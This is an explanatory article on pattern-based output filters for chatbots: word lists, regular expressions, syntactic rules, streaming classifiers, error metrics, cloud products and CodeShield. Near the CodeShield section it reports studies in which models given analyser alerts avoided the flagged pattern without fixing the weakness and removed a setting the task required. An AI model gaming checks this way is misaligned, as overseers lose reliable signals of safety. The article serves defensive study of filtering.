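# Keyword and Pattern Filters for Harmful AI Outputs: How They Work, What They Miss and What They Wrongly Block

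## What an output filter does and how its errors are counted

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An output filter is a separate program that checks the answer and determines whether it reaches the user. The simplest output filters, called pattern monitors, check text against a list of banned words, a formula for strings such as card numbers, or a simple grammar rule, without interpreting its meaning. Internet companies were already using such filters in the 1990s on text that people typed, and cloud providers now sell them for use with language models. These filters are cheap, and an operator can look up which entry caused a block. But they miss harmful text that avoids the listed patterns and block harmless text that contains one.

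### From obscenity filters to chatbots

False alarms drew public attention early. America Online (AOL), then a leading internet provider in the United States, screened its public message boards and chat groups for "dirty words", which in late 1995 included "breast". According to the American Civil Liberties Union's newsletter *Cyber-Liberties Update* (1995), the company backed down after breast cancer patients protested online for several days. When AOL entered the British market in 1996, people in the town of Scunthorpe could not register because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. According to Tedium (2016), customer support told one resident that the town was now "Sconthorpe" for sign-in purposes. Programmers still call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem, and it has also affected residents of Penistone and Clitheroe.

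A filter that compared whole words would have let Scunthorpe through but still blocked "breast", because that match was exact and only the surrounding text showed that the subject was medical. Filters that rewrite text can also corrupt harmless words. In 2001 Yahoo's email filter began replacing "eval", a programming command that attackers could abuse, with "review" even inside longer words, so "medieval" reached people's inboxes as "medireview".

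Moderators of online comments later turned to learned classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters for language models, lists two of these classifiers, Perspective API and OpenAI Moderation, among the tools for checking chatbot output. It also lists keyword detectors, as the most basic check.

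AOL's trouble with "breast" has a fairly close modern counterpart. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released its model Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to let benign uses through. It chose not to wait for better safeguards because that would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

### One request, from question to answer

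Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety*, describe a chatbot's defences as three layers. The innermost layer is the model's own safety training, the middle layer is standing instructions that steer the model while it writes, and the outermost layer is filters on requests and outputs.

Suppose a company has banned the word "sandwich" and a user asks for lunch ideas. The input filter finds no match in the request and passes it on. The model's reply recommends a cheese sandwich, and the output filter finds the match. What the filter does next depends on its settings. Bedrock Guardrails, a filtering product from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has three, according to the company's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. "Block" replaces the content with a fixed message. "Mask" replaces only the sensitive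 part with a tag such as {NAME}, and is available only for filters on sensitive information. "Detect" leaves the text unchanged and records the match, so that operators can look for false alarms before they let the filter block anything.

Another option is to hand the request to a different model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a safety classifier that can decline a request before any output or partway through it. The customer's software receives a refusal, usually with the policy area attached, and can have another Claude model answer instead. The response includes the name of the model that wrote it. Users of Anthropic's own apps can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses, according to Anthropic. OpenAI delays some requests involving cybersecurity or biology for an additional automated check, after which the answer either continues or is replaced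 by the notice "This content can't be shown".

An input filter saves the computation needed to write an answer that nobody will see. It cannot replace the check on output, because the request does not determine what the model will write. In the lunch example, a question that was harmless under the company's rule got an answer that broke the rule. Some users also disguise their requests to get past a system's safeguards, which is known as a jailbreak. Because every jailbreak aims at a harmful output, Wang and colleagues regard output filters as a crucial last line of defence.

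An output can be just as ambiguous on its own. A reader can tell that "Yes, with mustard" breaks the sandwich rule only if they know the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how much knowing the question helps by having people attack two systems meant to withhold information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One system had separate classifiers for input and output, and the attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries. The other judged each output together with its request, and the attackers found 2 in about 226,000. The second system's rate per query was less than half the first's, but 2 is too few to give a reliable rate, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

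### Kinds of monitor, from word lists to guard models

Monitors differ in how much of a text affects their decisions. With a word list, only the listed words matter. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, the word list in Bedrock Guardrails can hold up to 10,000 custom entries of at most three words each, and exact matches are blocked in both requests and responses. AWS also provides a list of profanities, which it keeps up to date.

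A regular expression is a formula that describes a set of strings, so one line can match every sequence of sixteen digits. It suits data with a fixed format, such as phone numbers and email addresses. AWS's product overview, *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, describes custom regular expressions alongside a statistical detector for the same sort of personal data.

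A shallow syntactic rule also checks word order and parts of speech or, in program code, how commands are arranged. Such a rule could flag "sandwich" only when it is the object of a verb, which would catch "toast the sandwich" but not "the sandwich shop is shut". Word lists, regular expressions and syntactic rules need no training, because a person writes the patterns and the filter checks whether a text matches them.

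A lexical classifier is the simplest kind of learned classifier. Its only inputs are counts of words or character sequences, and training on labelled examples gives each one a weight. For example, "sandwich" might raise the score and "museum" might lower it. The monitor flags the text when the total score passes a threshold.

A guard model is a language model trained to classify text, and it can take the whole conversation into account. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that the Qwen team trained on more than 1.19 million examples. The model covers 119 languages and dialects and labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial. The controversial label is for cases where applications or policies may disagree.

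Wang and colleagues say that rule-based filters are inexpensive and make decisions that are easy to explain, but miss attacks that fit no stored pattern. Learned classifiers generalise better to new attacks but need training data, and filters built on language models need the most computing.

### When the text appears before it is finished

Many chat services stream their answers, returning tokens "as soon as they're available", in the words of Microsoft's documentation. A filter that needs the complete answer then acts too late because, as *NExT-Guard* (2026) points out, flagging the finished text does not undo what the user has already read.

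AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes that operators of Bedrock Guardrails can choose between. In the default mode, the service holds back each chunk of text until the scan is complete, which adds some delay. In the other mode, the user gets each chunk immediately while the scan runs in the background, and may see inappropriate text until the scan catches up. Masking does not work in that mode, since a phone number, for example, would already be on the screen. Splitting text into chunks also complicates matching. If "sand" arrives in one chunk and "wich" in the next, a filter that checks each chunk separately misses "sandwich", so it has to keep the end of the previous chunk.

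Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built an output classifier that rescores the answer at every token and stops it once the score passes a threshold. A stop cannot be undone, so one high score ends the answer even if the rest would have been harmless. In their tests, one attack appeared to succeed completely, but the researchers then found that a flaw in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the text.

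A streaming classifier also has to decide before it has seen the rest of the response, a limit that *FreoStream* (2026) describes. As a compromise, *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs its check once per sentence. It holds each new sentence in a buffer, checks the answer so far while the model writes the next sentence, and then releases the held one. To score such systems, the paper uses a streaming false positive rate, which is the share of safe responses that a filter flags at any point.

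This rate can be much higher than a test on finished text suggests. On a benchmark that Yu and colleagues built, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer, the whole-response version of Qwen3Guard flagged 45% of safe responses at some point. Another guard model, LlamaGuard 3, flagged 59%. Both did well on the same benchmark when they saw only complete texts. The effect varies a lot with the material. On XSTest, an older test set, the two models flagged 5% and 15%. The filter that Yu and colleagues trained on partial text flagged 7.4% of safe responses across five benchmarks and caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences.

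A plain word list does not have this weakness. A banned word in the first sentence is still there when the text is complete, so a filter that waits for the end of each word gives the same result whether it checks the text during generation or afterward.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a model writes a million outputs, 0.1% of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

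| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the monitor flags, here 900 of 1,000. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 9,990 of 999,000. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Despite the high recall and low false positive rate, precision here is only 900 of 10,890, or about 8%, so roughly eleven of every twelve blocked texts are harmless.

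The cause is the rarity of harm. If π is the share of texts that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. For half of the flags in the example to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

Research on guard models often reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R. It equals 2PR / (P + R) and is low whenever either P or R is low. F1 depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless texts in the test. The monitor above has an F1 of about 0.15 on its million outputs, but the same recall and false positive rate would give an F1 of 0.94 on a test set in which half the texts are harmful. A high F1 on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms users will see.

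AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the share of texts that are harmful. Lowering a classifier's threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, and plotting recall against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (counting ties as half), so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. However, it includes performance at thresholds that no operator would use. A word list that yields only a yes or no has a single point rather than a curve, so the fair way to compare it with a classifier is by recall at the same false positive rate.

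It also matters whether a study scored requests or responses. Wang and colleagues define the false positive rate over harmless requests, while Yu and colleagues use safe responses. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, all seven rival guard models had a lower average F1 on English responses than on English requests. LlamaGuard 3, for example, scored 0.71 on responses and 0.79 on requests. The gap may not be only because responses are harder to classify, since the two sets of benchmarks differ, but a score on requests is still a poor substitute for a score on outputs.

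Deployed systems need to stay well below the 1% in the example. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised the share of Claude.ai traffic that was refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million. Cunningham and colleagues later reduced the share of production traffic their system flagged to 0.05%, or 500 per million. That figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, so the false alarms cannot exceed it.

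### Joining two monitors

Many systems run more than one monitor. Sharma and colleagues compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others. If the system blocks text when either of two monitors flags it, harmless text gets through only when both pass it. Two monitors with independent false positive rates of 1% pass 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of harmless text and wrongly block 1.99%. Ten such monitors would wrongly block 9.6%. Adding monitors also raises recall. Two independent monitors that each catch 90% of harmful text would jointly catch 99%.

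Both calculations make the generous assumption that the monitors' errors are independent. Words such as "kill" or "bypass" are common in harmful text but also have harmless uses. Two monitors that both react to these words will tend to raise false alarms on the same texts and miss the same harmful ones. When they do, the second monitor adds few false alarms and little protection.

The opposite rule is to block a text only if both monitors flag it. If the monitors are independent, this lowers the false positive rate to 0.01% and recall to 81%. A cascade applies this rule and also saves computation, because a lightweight monitor checks every text and passes only those it flags to a more demanding one. *PGuard* (2026) describes a cascade in which a token-by-token filter runs before a slower guard model that reasons about each flagged case. In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested,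 the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second, a rate no service could tolerate if every flag meant a refusal. Together with other efficiency gains, the design cut computation to less than a fifth of what their earlier single classifier needed. Texts that the first stage misses never reach the second, so the researchers set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks collected in their internal tests.

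## How word lists, regular expressions and syntactic rules decide

A pattern monitor puts the text into a standard form, splits it into words, searches for the listed patterns, adds up the matches and compares the total with a threshold. Each step involves choices that affect which texts match, so two filters with the same word list can give different results.

### A match, step by step

Take the company from the lunch example, which does not want its chatbot to recommend sandwiches. Its filter has a single entry, "sandwich".

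The filter starts with normalisation, which removes differences that should not matter, most commonly by converting everything to lower case. TrueFoundry's filter, described in *Word Filtering*, ignores capital letters unless the operator changes the setting. A similar filter from the chatbot company Ingenious, described in *Denied words*, also ignores punctuation, so the entry "crypto" matches both "CRYPTO" and "crypto!". An older moderation service, described in Microsoft's *Text moderation concepts*, can return a copy of the text with its spelling corrected, so that "lazzy dog" becomes "lazy dog".

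Next the filter splits the text into words. TrueFoundry's filter matches whole words by default, so "sandwich" does not match "sandwiches" or "sandwiched", and the operator has to list those forms separately. Searching for the letters anywhere in the text would find all three, but this method also matches harmless words, and filters have blocked residents of Scunthorpe because the town's name contains an obscenity. Hyphens need their own rule, since "sandwich-maker" could count as one word or two. Thai and Japanese put no spaces between words, so a filter for those languages needs an extra program to find the word boundaries.

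The company's filter then searches the output. The table shows what the filter does with four harmless outputs if it ignores case and punctuation and matches whole words.

| Output | Match? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Try our cheese sandwich." | Yes | Hit |
| "Put some cheese between two slices of bread." | No | Miss |
| "Sandwich is a town in Kent." | Yes | False alarm |
| "Today's special: SANDWICH!" | Yes, after normalisation | Hit gained by normalisation |

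Lower-casing produces both the last hit and the false alarm about Kent. A case-sensitive filter would have skipped the town's name because of its capital letter, but it would also have missed any recommendation that began with "Sandwich".

The simplest filters block an output after a single match. Others give each pattern a weight and add up the weights of the patterns they find. Suppose "sandwich" has a weight of 5, "bread" 3 and "slices" 2, and the filter flags any text that scores at least 5. The output about cheese and bread now scores 5, so the filter catches it, but it also wrongly flags "The bakery sells its bread in slices". A person chooses these weights by hand, whereas a lexical classifier learns its weights.

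Finally, the filter acts on the match. TrueFoundry's filter can replace the matched word with "[FILTERED]", while Ingenious's can discard the model's answer and start a passage scripted for that situation.

### Thousands of phrases in one pass

A filter can search an answer for every entry on its list in a single pass. *Efficient string matching* (Aho and Corasick, 1975) describes how to turn the whole list into one machine that processes the text one character at a time. Searching for each entry separately would take 10,000 passes through every answer for a list of 10,000 entries, the most that Bedrock's custom list allows.

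Suppose the list contains "ham sandwich" and "sandwich spread". The program first builds a tree in which each path from the root spells an entry, and entries that begin with the same letters share the start of their path. It then gives each point in the tree a failure link, which it follows when the next character doesn't match. The link leads to the point for the longest ending of the matched text, short of the whole, that also begins an entry. From the end of "ham sandwich", the link leads to the end of "sandwich" on the path for "sandwich spread".

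When the machine processes "ham sandwich spread", it reaches the end of "ham sandwich" after twelve characters and reports a match. The next character is a space, which doesn't continue that path, so the machine follows the failure link to the point for "sandwich" on the other path. The link leads there because "sandwich" is both the end of "ham sandwich" and the beginning of "sandwich spread". That path continues with a space, so the machine finds the second phrase without rereading any text. If "sandwich" were also an entry, the machine would report it together with "ham sandwich", because each point in the tree also stores the shorter entries that end there.

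The length of the list hardly affects the speed of the search. Each character takes the machine at most one level deeper into the tree, and each failure link takes it at least one level back up. The machine cannot go up more levels than it has gone down, so searching a text of n characters takes at most 2n moves, of which at most n are failure links, whether the list has ten entries or ten thousand. Building the tree takes time proportional to the combined length of the entries, but the program does this only once. The method made a library's bibliographic search program 5 to 10 times as fast.

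The machine matches strings of characters without regard to word boundaries, so a filter that matches only whole words also checks whether there is a letter directly before or after each match.

### From a regular expression to an automaton

Listing phrases becomes tedious when they vary in a regular way, and a single regular expression can replace the list. *Regular Expressions*, Sedgewick and Wayne's lecture slides for their algorithms textbook, shows how to build larger patterns from smaller ones by joining them in sequence, offering alternatives or allowing repetition. In `toast(ed)? (ham|cheese) sandwich(es)?`, the vertical bar separates alternatives and each question mark makes the part before it optional, so the pattern matches eight phrases, from "toast ham sandwich" to "toasted cheese sandwiches". A pattern can also match infinitely many phrases. The plus sign in `so+ tasty` lets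 the "o" appear one or more times, so the pattern matches "so tasty", "soo tasty" and so on.

A program can search with such a pattern by turning it into a finite automaton, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. For `sandwich(es)?`, the automaton starts in state 0 and moves forward one state with each correct letter. It reaches state 8 after reading "sandwich", which counts as a match. An "e" then takes it to state 9, and an "s" after that takes it to state 10, which also counts as a match. Aho and Corasick's machine is also a finite automaton, built from a plain list of phrases.

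When a pattern contains alternatives, the next character may fit more than one of them. In `(ham|hot dog) roll`, for example, an "h" could begin either "ham" or "hot dog". The automaton therefore tracks every state it could be in. If it has m states and the text has n characters, the work is at most proportional to m × n.

Many programming languages use another method, called backtracking. The program tries one option until it fails, then returns to the last choice and tries the next. This is usually fast, but for some patterns the number of combinations grows exponentially. *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast* (Cox, 2007) demonstrates the problem with a pattern made of n optional copies of the letter "a" followed by n compulsory ones. For n = 3, the pattern is `a?a?a?aaa`, which can match the text "aaa" only if every optional "a" is left unused, because the compulsory part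 takes up all three letters. A backtracking program tries to use the optional letters first, and in the worst case it goes through all 2ⁿ combinations before it finds the match. For n = 30, that is about a billion combinations, while an automaton with roughly 60 states needs about 1,800 steps to process the 30 characters. In Cox's tests, the programming language Perl took over sixty seconds on a pattern of this kind.

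*Regular Expression Matching* (Cox, 2009) compared backtracking with automata. At the time, Python, Perl and the widely used PCRE library used backtracking, and the search tools awk and egrep used automata. If an output filter stalls while matching, the user has to wait. If the operator has set a time limit and it runs out, the filter must either block an answer that may be harmless or release one that it has not checked.

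Regex engines still use backtracking partly because it makes some extra features easy to provide. One is the lookahead, a condition on the text that follows a match. For example, the pattern `sandwich(?! board)` matches "sandwich" except where " board" comes next. Another is the backreference, which requires an earlier piece of text to appear again and can find, for instance, any word typed twice. No finite automaton can do that for words of every length, because a fixed number of states can't store an arbitrarily long word.

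RE2, a matching library that Cox wrote, leaves out such features to guarantee that search time grows no faster than m × n, as *Regex engine internals as a library* explains. Some filters for language models make the same tradeoff. Bifrost's *Custom Regex* describes one that runs on RE2 and rejects lookaheads, lookbehinds (conditions on the text before a match) and backreferences. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails does not support lookaheads or lookbehinds either. An operator who wants to mask every email address except the company's help desk would naturally write the exception as a lookahead. An automaton can handle that exception because the help desk's address is a fixed string, but the pattern is long and error-prone without a lookahead.

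### What the text around a match changes

Consider three outputs from the company's chatbot:

- "The sandwich is excellent today."
- "Please don't order the sandwich."
- "One critic wrote 'get the sandwich' and later regretted it."

All three contain the banned word, but only the first recommends a sandwich. The second warns against one, and the third reports someone else's advice.

An operator could add an exception that ignores the word when "don't" comes shortly before it. That would allow the second output, but it would also let through "Don't miss the sandwich", which is a recommendation. The operator could write a pattern for each such case, but there is no fixed list of ways to negate, report or condemn something. The relevant context can also be far from the word. If a chatbot writes a play in which a waiter tells a customer to order the sandwich, the only sign that this is dialogue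 may be a stage direction several pages earlier.

Finite automata also cannot check nesting of unlimited depth. Suppose an automaton with five states has to check that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. If it reads one, two, three, four, five and six opening brackets in separate trials, at least two of the six inputs must leave it in the same state. It will then accept the same number of closing brackets after both, which is wrong for at least one of them. The argument works for any number of states. Quotations inside quotations raise the same difficulty, but ordinary prose rarely nests them more than two or three deep, which a modest automaton can handle. The open-ended variety of language is a bigger obstacle for a word filter.

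Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues surveyed filters on both requests and outputs in *Foundation Models as Guardrails* and found that keyword and regular-expression filters often fail to capture context. Cloudflare, writing about request filters in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, sees some value in keyword lists for precise subjects but finds their recall poor.

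### Rules on word order and parts of speech

The simplest shallow syntactic rule is a word-order template, such as "make" followed by up to three other words and then "sandwich". It matches "make yourself a sandwich", but it also matches "make sure the sandwich shop is open". It misses "a sandwich is easy to make".

Other rules rely on a tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. In "two meetings sandwich the lunch break", the banned word "sandwich" is a verb, so a rule that requires a noun correctly ignores the sentence. The same rule still flags a mention of the sandwich shop, because "sandwich" is a noun there. Taggers also make mistakes, particularly on slang and fragments, and each mistake can cause a miss or a false alarm.

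Program code suits this approach better than prose because a programming language has an exact grammar. A parser can convert a program into a syntax tree that records which function each line calls and with what arguments. Python's `eval` command, for example, runs any text as a program, which is dangerous if the text comes from a stranger. A text search for "eval(" also matches a comment that warns against using it and a call to a function named `medieval`. A rule on the syntax tree matches only actual calls to `eval`, regardless of spacing.

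Static analysers check code without running it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes two that rely largely on shallow syntactic rules. Bandit builds a Python program's syntax tree and runs a series of checks on it. Semgrep lets people write rules that resemble the code they are looking for. More advanced analysers, such as CodeQL, also trace how data moves from one function to another.

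### CodeShield and the checking of generated code

Meta's CodeShield applies rules of this kind to code that language models write. It is meant to stop insecure code, such as a program that would let an attacker read a database, from reaching a company's products. It does not determine whether the user meant harm. Meta released CodeShield with the Llama 3 models in 2024, and it is now part of a larger package for AI agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents this package as a last layer of defence. The package also has scanners that any developer who can write a regular expression can customise.

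CodeShield combines Semgrep rules with regular expressions. According to Meta's *CodeShield*, it covers eight programming languages and more than 50 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue. A first layer of light pattern matching takes under 100 milliseconds and passes anything suspicious to a more thorough analysis, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. In Meta's systems, about 90% of cases need only the first layer.

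CodeShield's accuracy is usually given as 96% precision and 79% recall, which *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports for the Insecure Code Detector, CodeShield's library of rules. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, who built the library with 189 rules, first reported these figures in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (2023). They had language models complete programming tasks, labelled 50 of the completions in each programming language by hand as secure or insecure, and compared the labels with the detector's results.

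Bhatt and colleagues ran the detector over a large collection of open-source code and built each task around a place where it had found an insecure practice. The sample therefore over-represents weaknesses that the rules already cover, and recall on other weaknesses could be much lower.

Recall was lower in an outside test. In *STELP*, Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) took 164 short, safe programs and had a language model insert problems such as endless loops and unsafe commands. Human reviewers removed the faulty results, leaving 470 unsafe programs. CodeShield blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones. The researchers were testing a rival to their own tool on a benchmark they had made, and many of the inserted problems may fall outside what CodeShield was designed to find.

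The STELP tool uses an allowlist instead of a blocklist. The operator specifies which parts of the programming language are allowed, and STELP rejects any program whose syntax tree contains anything else. It blocked all the unsafe programs and allowed 98.1% of the safe ones. The drawback is that the operator has to anticipate everything that legitimate programs need.

CodeShield's high precision also depends on how much of the code is insecure. Bhatt and colleagues found that models suggested insecure code about 30% of the time across their tasks. If the hand-labelled sample had a similar share, a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% imply a false positive rate of about 1.4%. If only 1% of the code were insecure, the same detector would have a precision of about 36%. With the rates from Shinde and colleagues' test, its precision would be about 9%.

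The rules almost never detect some kinds of weakness. Lunghi and colleagues had three language models write Python programs for several sets of tasks, and judged the programs' security separately from the analysers' alerts. One set, SecEvalPlus, targets 25 common types of weakness, many of which leave no recognisable pattern in the code. Bandit and Semgrep flagged at most 5.6% of the SecEvalPlus programs that worked but failed the security tests. A missing permission check is a typical example of a weakness that is hard to detect this way, because there is no line of code for a rule to match.

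The same study shows that acting on a match that is wrong in context can break a program. One Semgrep rule flags any server that accepts connections from every network address. A second set of tasks required this setting so that test programs could reach the server from outside. When the researchers passed the alert to the models during generation, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to put the task first, and the servers could not be reached.

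A fall in the number of alerts also does not prove that code has become safer. On a third set of tasks, chosen because the analysers raise alerts on them, feeding the alerts back to the models significantly increased the share of working programs with no alerts in all 12 comparisons. A separate judge, checked against human labels, found a significant gain in security in only 2 of them. Models can evidently use an alert to avoid the pattern without fixing the weakness, so a pattern monitor's own alert count is a poor measure of how well it works.

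### What cloud providers offer

Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial filters are simpler than CodeShield. Both let customers supplement the built-in learned classifiers with their own words and patterns. The limits are as follows.

| Filter | What it matches | Size limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock word filter | Exact words and phrases | 10,000 entries of up to three words |
| Bedrock custom regular expression | Patterns without lookaheads or lookbehinds | 500 characters per pattern |
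| Azure OpenAI blocklist | Exact terms or regular expressions | 10,000 terms per list, 1,000 characters each |
| Azure AI Content Safety blocklist | Listed terms | 10,000 terms across all lists, 128 characters each |

Bedrock limits each blocked phrase to three words, fewer than most sentences contain. To block a longer sentence, an operator has to list a distinctive fragment of it or write a regular expression. AWS lets the operator set different actions for requests and responses.

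Amazon Bedrock's word filters support English, French and Spanish, according to AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, while the standard version of its learned content filters supports dozens of languages. AWS warns that its guardrails are ineffective in unsupported languages and recommends testing them in each language a customer plans to use.

Azure OpenAI returns an error to the customer's software if a request contains a blocked term. If the model's answer contains one, Microsoft explains, the request still counts as successful, but the answer stops at the match and a note in the response shows which list caused it. A new term can take around five minutes to become active, which is quick compared with retraining a classifier.

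Azure AI Content Safety, a separate moderation service, returns the matched term and its position in the text. According to Microsoft, it can also stop as soon as it finds a blocked term and skip the learned classifiers. That saves computation on texts the operator would block anyway, but the operator then has no classifier results to help judge whether the match was a false alarm.

### When the forbidden thing is a string

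Patterns work best when the rule concerns the characters themselves. For example, a company that bans payment card numbers from its chatbot's answers wants them blocked even when the text quotes, negates or condemns them.

A pattern can be more selective when the data it looks for has more structure. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* (PII stands for personally identifiable information) lists the formats of many kinds of personal data. For example, a US individual taxpayer number has nine digits, the first is 9 and the fourth is 7 or 8, so only 2% of random nine-digit numbers fit. US bank routing numbers also have nine digits, but the page gives no further structure for them, and a pattern based on length alone would match every nine-digit order number.

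Some numbers have a built-in check. Canadian social insurance numbers, like payment card numbers, use the Luhn algorithm. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The number is valid only if the total is a multiple of 10. AWS illustrates the Canadian format with 123-456-789, which fits the pattern but fails the check because its Luhn total is 47.

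About one random number in ten passes the Luhn check by chance. Suppose a company's outputs contain 100 real card numbers and 900 order numbers, all sixteen digits long. A pattern for sixteen digits flags all 1,000, so its precision is 10%. Adding the Luhn check removes about 810 of the order numbers and keeps every real card number, which raises precision to about 53%. Also checking for the opening digits that card companies use would remove more order numbers. AWS publishes no precision figures alongside its formats, and each company's result will depend on what other long numbers its chatbot writes.

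Access keys, the long codes that programs use in place of passwords, vary in the same way. Where the issuer begins every key with the same letters, a short pattern finds them with few false alarms. Without such a prefix, a key is a string of random characters. AWS notes that the same string could be an encryption key or a user's ID depending on the text around it. Bedrock's ready-made detectors for personal data therefore use context. They can recognise a card from its last four digits, whereas a pattern for four digits would also flag every four-digit year.

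Even an accurate filter protects only the text it checks. Bedrock's sensitive-information filter does not examine what a model passes to other software. AWS explains that if an AI agent uses a tool to write a customer's email address into a file, the filter does not mask it. When the filter masks an address in the chat, the original still remains in some records because the guardrail's report on the match includes the unmasked value.

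A match is clearest when the operator has invented the string. A company can plant a random marker in a confidential document and block any output that contains it. If the marker has 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, the chance of it appearing by accident at a given place in a text is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. A match therefore almost certainly means that the model copied from the document or from something that quotes it. A summary in the model's own words will leave out the marker, so the filter won't block it.

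## Pattern rules and learned classifiers tested on the same data

Most harmful text contains no card number or planted marker, so to catch it an operator has to choose between hand-written patterns and a model trained on examples. Lexical classifiers fall in between, because they learn from examples but use only words and character sequences. Researchers have compared these classifiers with neural networks several times, mostly on users' requests rather than models' outputs. The two kinds score almost the same on test data that resembles the training data. On other data the results vary widely, and much of the variation seems to come from what each model was trained on.

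### From word counts to a score

A lexical classifier first turns a text into numbers. Plain counts would let words such as "the" dominate, so most systems use TF-IDF (term frequency-inverse document frequency), which multiplies each count by a measure of the word's rarity:

tfidf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t)).

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times term t occurs in document d, N is the number of training documents, and df(t) is the number of training documents that contain t. Suppose the company in the lunch example has 1,000 past chatbot answers. If 990 contain "the", that word's rarity factor is ln(1000/990), or about 0.01. If 10 contain "sandwich", its factor is ln(100), or about 4.6, so one "sandwich" counts as much as about 460 uses of "the". Many programs also rescale the numbers so that long texts do not score higher just for being long.

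A linear model then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = b + Σ w(t) × tfidf(t, d).

Logistic regression, a common linear model, converts the score s to a probability with 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A linear support vector machine (SVM) uses the same kind of sum but chooses the weights to leave the widest possible gap between harmful and harmless examples.

Suppose training gives "sandwich" a weight of 0.5, "bread" 0.3, "cheese" 0.2, "museum" −0.4 and every other word 0, with b = −1. If "bread" occurs in 40 of the past answers, "cheese" in 50 and "museum" in 20, four new outputs get the following scores.

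| Output | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Try our cheese sandwich." | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| "Put some cheese between two slices of bread." | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| "The sandwich shop is next to the museum." | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| "Have a toastie." | −1.0 | 0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches the second output, which a word list containing only "sandwich" would miss, and correctly passes the third. It misses the fourth because "toastie" was not in the training data and has no weight. When a text contains no words from the training data, the score is b, which can still give a high probability that the text is harmless.

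Single-word counts also ignore word order, so classifiers often count pairs of neighbouring words too, such as "don't order". Some count short character sequences, so "sandwiches" and the misspelling "sandwhich" still share "sandw".

### Three tests on the same requests

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared regular expressions, lexical classifiers and neural models on requests rather than outputs. They gathered 43,523 different prompts from nine public collections and built three test sets. Jailbreak attempts and other malicious requests made up 55% of the prompts.

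- The familiar set has 5,924 prompts. All nine collections contributed to both the training data and the test.
- The source-shift set has 3,296 prompts from five of the collections, with the other four reserved for training.
- The disguised set is a copy of the familiar set with some letters replaced by similar-looking digits or symbols, some typing errors and some invisible characters.

The lexical classifiers were three SVMs and two models that combine many decision trees, LightGBM and a random forest. All five used TF-IDF plus eight simple measurements, such as the prompt's length and its share of capital letters. Two of the three neural models, DeBERTa-v3 and Gemma-2-2B, are transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. The third, Mamba-130M, reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it. The table shows F1 on each set, with time and cost where Majhi and colleagues estimated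 them.

| Classifier | Familiar | Source-shift | Disguised | Time per request | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on words | 0.964 | 0.424 | 0.910 | 3.4 ms | $0.17 |
| SVM on characters | 0.959 | 0.388 | 0.933 | 4.6 ms | |
| SVM on both | 0.964 | 0.379 | 0.932 | 5.3 ms | |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 | 49.4 ms | $2.77 |
| Random forest | 0.960 | 0.114 | 0.939 | 67.2 ms | |
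| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 | 24.3 ms | $6.80 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 0.645 | 0.684 | 27.5 ms | $7.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 | 48.5 ms | $13.54 |

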